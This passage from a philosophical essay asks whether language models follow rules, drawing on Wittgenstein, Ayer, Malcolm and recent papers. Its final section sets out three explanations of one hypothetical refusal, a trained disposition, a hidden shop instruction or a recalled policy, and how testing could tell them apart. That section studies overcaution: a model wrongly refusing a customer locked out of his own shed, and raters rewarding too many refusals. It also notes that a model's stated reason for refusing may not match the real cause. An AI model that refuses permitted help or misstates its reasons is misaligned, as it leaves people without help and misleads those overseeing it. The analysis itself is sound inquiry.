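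*Asymmetric Communication* therefore treats rule-following as a position, like that of a judge, rather than an ability. A member of the public who knows the law perfectly and gives flawless verdicts from the gallery has not convicted anybody. Fenoglio accepts that no behaviour could give an artificial system this position, but he leaves open whether future institutions might. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from stronger premises. It says that taking part in norms requires experience, intentionality and accountability, and it distinguishes this from being something that people use within their norms. On this view, human feedback only looks like giving reasons, and rewarding or punishing a model for its moves would be meaningless.

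The comparison with a judge suits some rules better than others. Only someone who holds an office can convict, but a child can count wrongly before anyone holds her responsible for anything. Fenoglio could reply that adults already hold her to account when they make her count again. But then accountability amounts to something like correction, and people correct models constantly. He also writes that a model can't have internalised the raters' reasons because there is nowhere inside it for reasons to be. That seems hard to reconcile with his own account, because if following a rule is a matter of having a position in a practice, what is inside anyone shouldn't matter. It also isn't obvious where the reasons are in a pupil.

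Leighton makes the best case that a model has some part in the practice. He starts from the idea that language serves to help people coordinate, and argues that this requires responding suitably to what others say, repairing misunderstandings, and changing course after a correction. Language models do all three. He calls them *norm-sensitive*, meaning that they track norms and adjust when they have violated one. He denies that they are *norm-responsible*, which would require them to recognise that the norms bind them and to take responsibility for their claims as commitments. He regards the two as different in kind.

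One can strengthen his case by noting that correction now runs in both directions, since models correct people's grammar and arithmetic, and people often accept that they were wrong. As *Normative Conflicts* notes, the feedback in fine-tuning can also come from a machine, so a model may both assess other models' answers and have its own assessed. Much of the visible activity of holding one another to account, which Rouse thought essential to a practice, already takes place. Fenoglio could reply that people chose the machine assessor and can overrule it, but a teacher still corrects her pupils even though the headmaster chose her and can overrule her.

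By Leighton's definition, a model can be norm-sensitive through learned patterns alone, without grasping the norm as a norm. Even a dog that sits more promptly after a scolding is slightly norm-sensitive. So Leighton gives good reasons to say that models take part in people's practice of correction, but taking part in this sense isn't yet following a rule. The mistaken objections are useful here because they distinguish a participant that merely gives way when corrected from one that can tell a good correction from a bad one.

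Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, raise a different objection to dismissing such evidence. In John Searle's story, a man in a room knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by looking up what to write in an English rulebook. If good answers are no reason to credit the room with understanding, they argue, then similar behaviour would be no reason to credit people with it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says that behaviour is no evidence of understanding, but it is less troubling for someone who counts it as some evidence, because we also know that other people learned to speak much as we did. Searle's man is following a rule, as the clerk with the book of sums was, though it is the rulebook's rule and not a rule of Chinese. A language model differs from the room because it has no one inside it reading the weights.

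### Does the description matter?

Wu and Xiao doubt that much depends on the answer. Their agents behaved as if they had a rule for which signal to send in which state, although nobody had stated the rule and the agents did not represent it as a rule. According to Wu and Xiao, people with different philosophical views will disagree about whether this is following a rule or only acting in accord with one, but "the structural facts are the same either way".

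This is true of some disagreements. Malcolm and Ayer could agree about every signal and every weight and still disagree about whether two networks make a community, or whether they need one to follow a rule. But a philosopher's commitments also affect which facts she looks for. Someone who thinks that rule-following requires self-correction will care a great deal that the agents repeated the wrong signal more often than they sent the right one. She might change her mind about the agents after a further experiment without changing her philosophy.

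*The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) is less neutral about a similar pair of trained agents. It claims that their signals meet Wittgenstein's demand for a public criterion of correctness, because each agent has a partner and both lose reward when they miscommunicate. But the experimenters' program gives out the reward. If a programming error rewarded the agents for confusing two signals, they would learn to confuse them, and the paper doesn't explain how either could discover the mistake. In the village where the schoolmaster taught everyone to forget the carry, a man could discover the mistake by counting a pile of coins.

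### What Ayer's view would allow

Suppose a language model runs overnight on an isolated computer, working through a list of sums. It writes 115 for 68 + 57, checks the answer by a second method, gets 125 and replaces the first result. In the morning, a power cut wipes the disk before anyone has read it. On Fenoglio's account, an output that nobody reads has no standing in communication. Ayer would presumably not have taken this as a reason to deny that the model had corrected a mistake, since his islander can misname a bird whether or not Man Friday ever arrives.

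On the individual view, then, we can't rule out the model merely because it bears no responsibility or belongs to no community. But Ayer's argument gives little support to the claim that a model follows rules. His islander was a human being who could recognise and remember things, and the only question was whether his solitude mattered. With a language model, we are unsure about everything Ayer took for granted. Its situation is almost the reverse of the islander's, since it has been exposed to more human language than any person has, and we don't know whether it treats any of that language as a standard for its own.

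*Language as Mathematical Structure* (2026) suggests that an internally coherent system of meanings could arise without any shared practice because linguistic regularities come from mathematical constraints. This looks similar to Ayer's view that a lone islander could have a language, but Ayer also needed the islander to be able to misapply a word. If the islander's use of "gull" had to have the structure it has, he could not have applied the word to the wrong bird.

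Malcolm's version of the community view may be more favorable to the model than one would expect. A defender could say that training gave the model a past among people who calculate, like the castaway's. Malcolm would probably have answered that training on the text of lessons, even a million of them, is different from attending one.

### Three explanations of one refusal

At least three different things could have led the model to refuse to help with the neighbour's shed, and its words could be the same in each case.

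The model's refusal may be a disposition left by training. During fine-tuning, raters preferred refusals of requests like this one, so the model became likely to refuse them. This could have happened without anyone showing the model a sentence about burglary.

It may instead result from a written instruction in the model's input. A hardware shop that uses the model on its website can instruct it never to explain how to open a lock, using text that comes before every conversation and that customers don't see. The model processes this text together with the customer's question.

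The model may instead have learned to recall a policy and apply it. In 2024, OpenAI researchers described a training method called *deliberative alignment*. They gave a model the text of safety policies along with a request, and had it reason about the policies before answering. They then removed the policies from the input and trained a model on the reasoning and the answers. A model trained this way can write out the relevant part of a policy before it answers, even though the policy isn't in its input.

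The *Blue Book* counts a rule as involved in a process if an expression of the rule is part of that process. The shop's instruction and the recalled policy meet this test, but the disposition does not. Still, a model can quote a policy and do something else, just as a pupil can write *x*² and keep doubling numbers instead of squaring them.

The explanations lead to different predictions. If the refusal depends on the shop's instruction, it should stop when the shop deletes the instruction. If it comes from a disposition or a recalled policy, it should continue. Rewriting the published policy changes neither the disposition nor what the model recalls until the developer retrains the model, so the model may go on citing last year's policy. Deleting the instruction isn't a perfect test, because training may have left a disposition to refuse the same requests. The shop could get a clearer result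 with an instruction that training is unlikely to have covered, such as never mentioning brass hinges.

They also differ on the customer who is locked out of his own shed. A disposition will probably make the model refuse him if his request is worded like the burglars' requests in its training. The shop's instruction makes no exception for owners, so it requires a refusal. A recalled policy that forbids only entry without permission should lead the model to help him.

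If the model refuses this customer anyway, the refusal is right by the shop's instruction but wrong by the developer's policy. A shop that wants a different result must rewrite its instruction, while the developer has to find out what went wrong. The raters may have rewarded too many refusals, or the model may have recalled the policy correctly and misjudged the case. Fenoglio compares such failures to metal fatigue in an aircraft, which engineers can investigate without supposing that the aircraft wants anything. This is sensible advice for finding the fault, even for someone who rejects his view of rules. But an engineer who thinks the model has only a disposition will look for more examples to train on, while one who thinks it applies a policy will also look at the policy's wording.

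Suppose, finally, that the model adds, "My guidelines don't allow me to help with this." If a disposition caused the refusal, the sentence may accurately describe how the model tends to behave, but it isn't a report of having consulted anything. The model may have learned the sentence along with the refusal. If the shop's instruction is in the input, the tester can delete it and see whether both the refusal and the sentence disappear. If the model recalled a policy in the text before its answer, she can edit that text, for example by changing "without the owner's permission" to "after dark", and let the model continue from there. If the model now helps the customer at noon, the recalled text affected its answer. If it still refuses and cites the owner's permission, something else probably caused the refusal.
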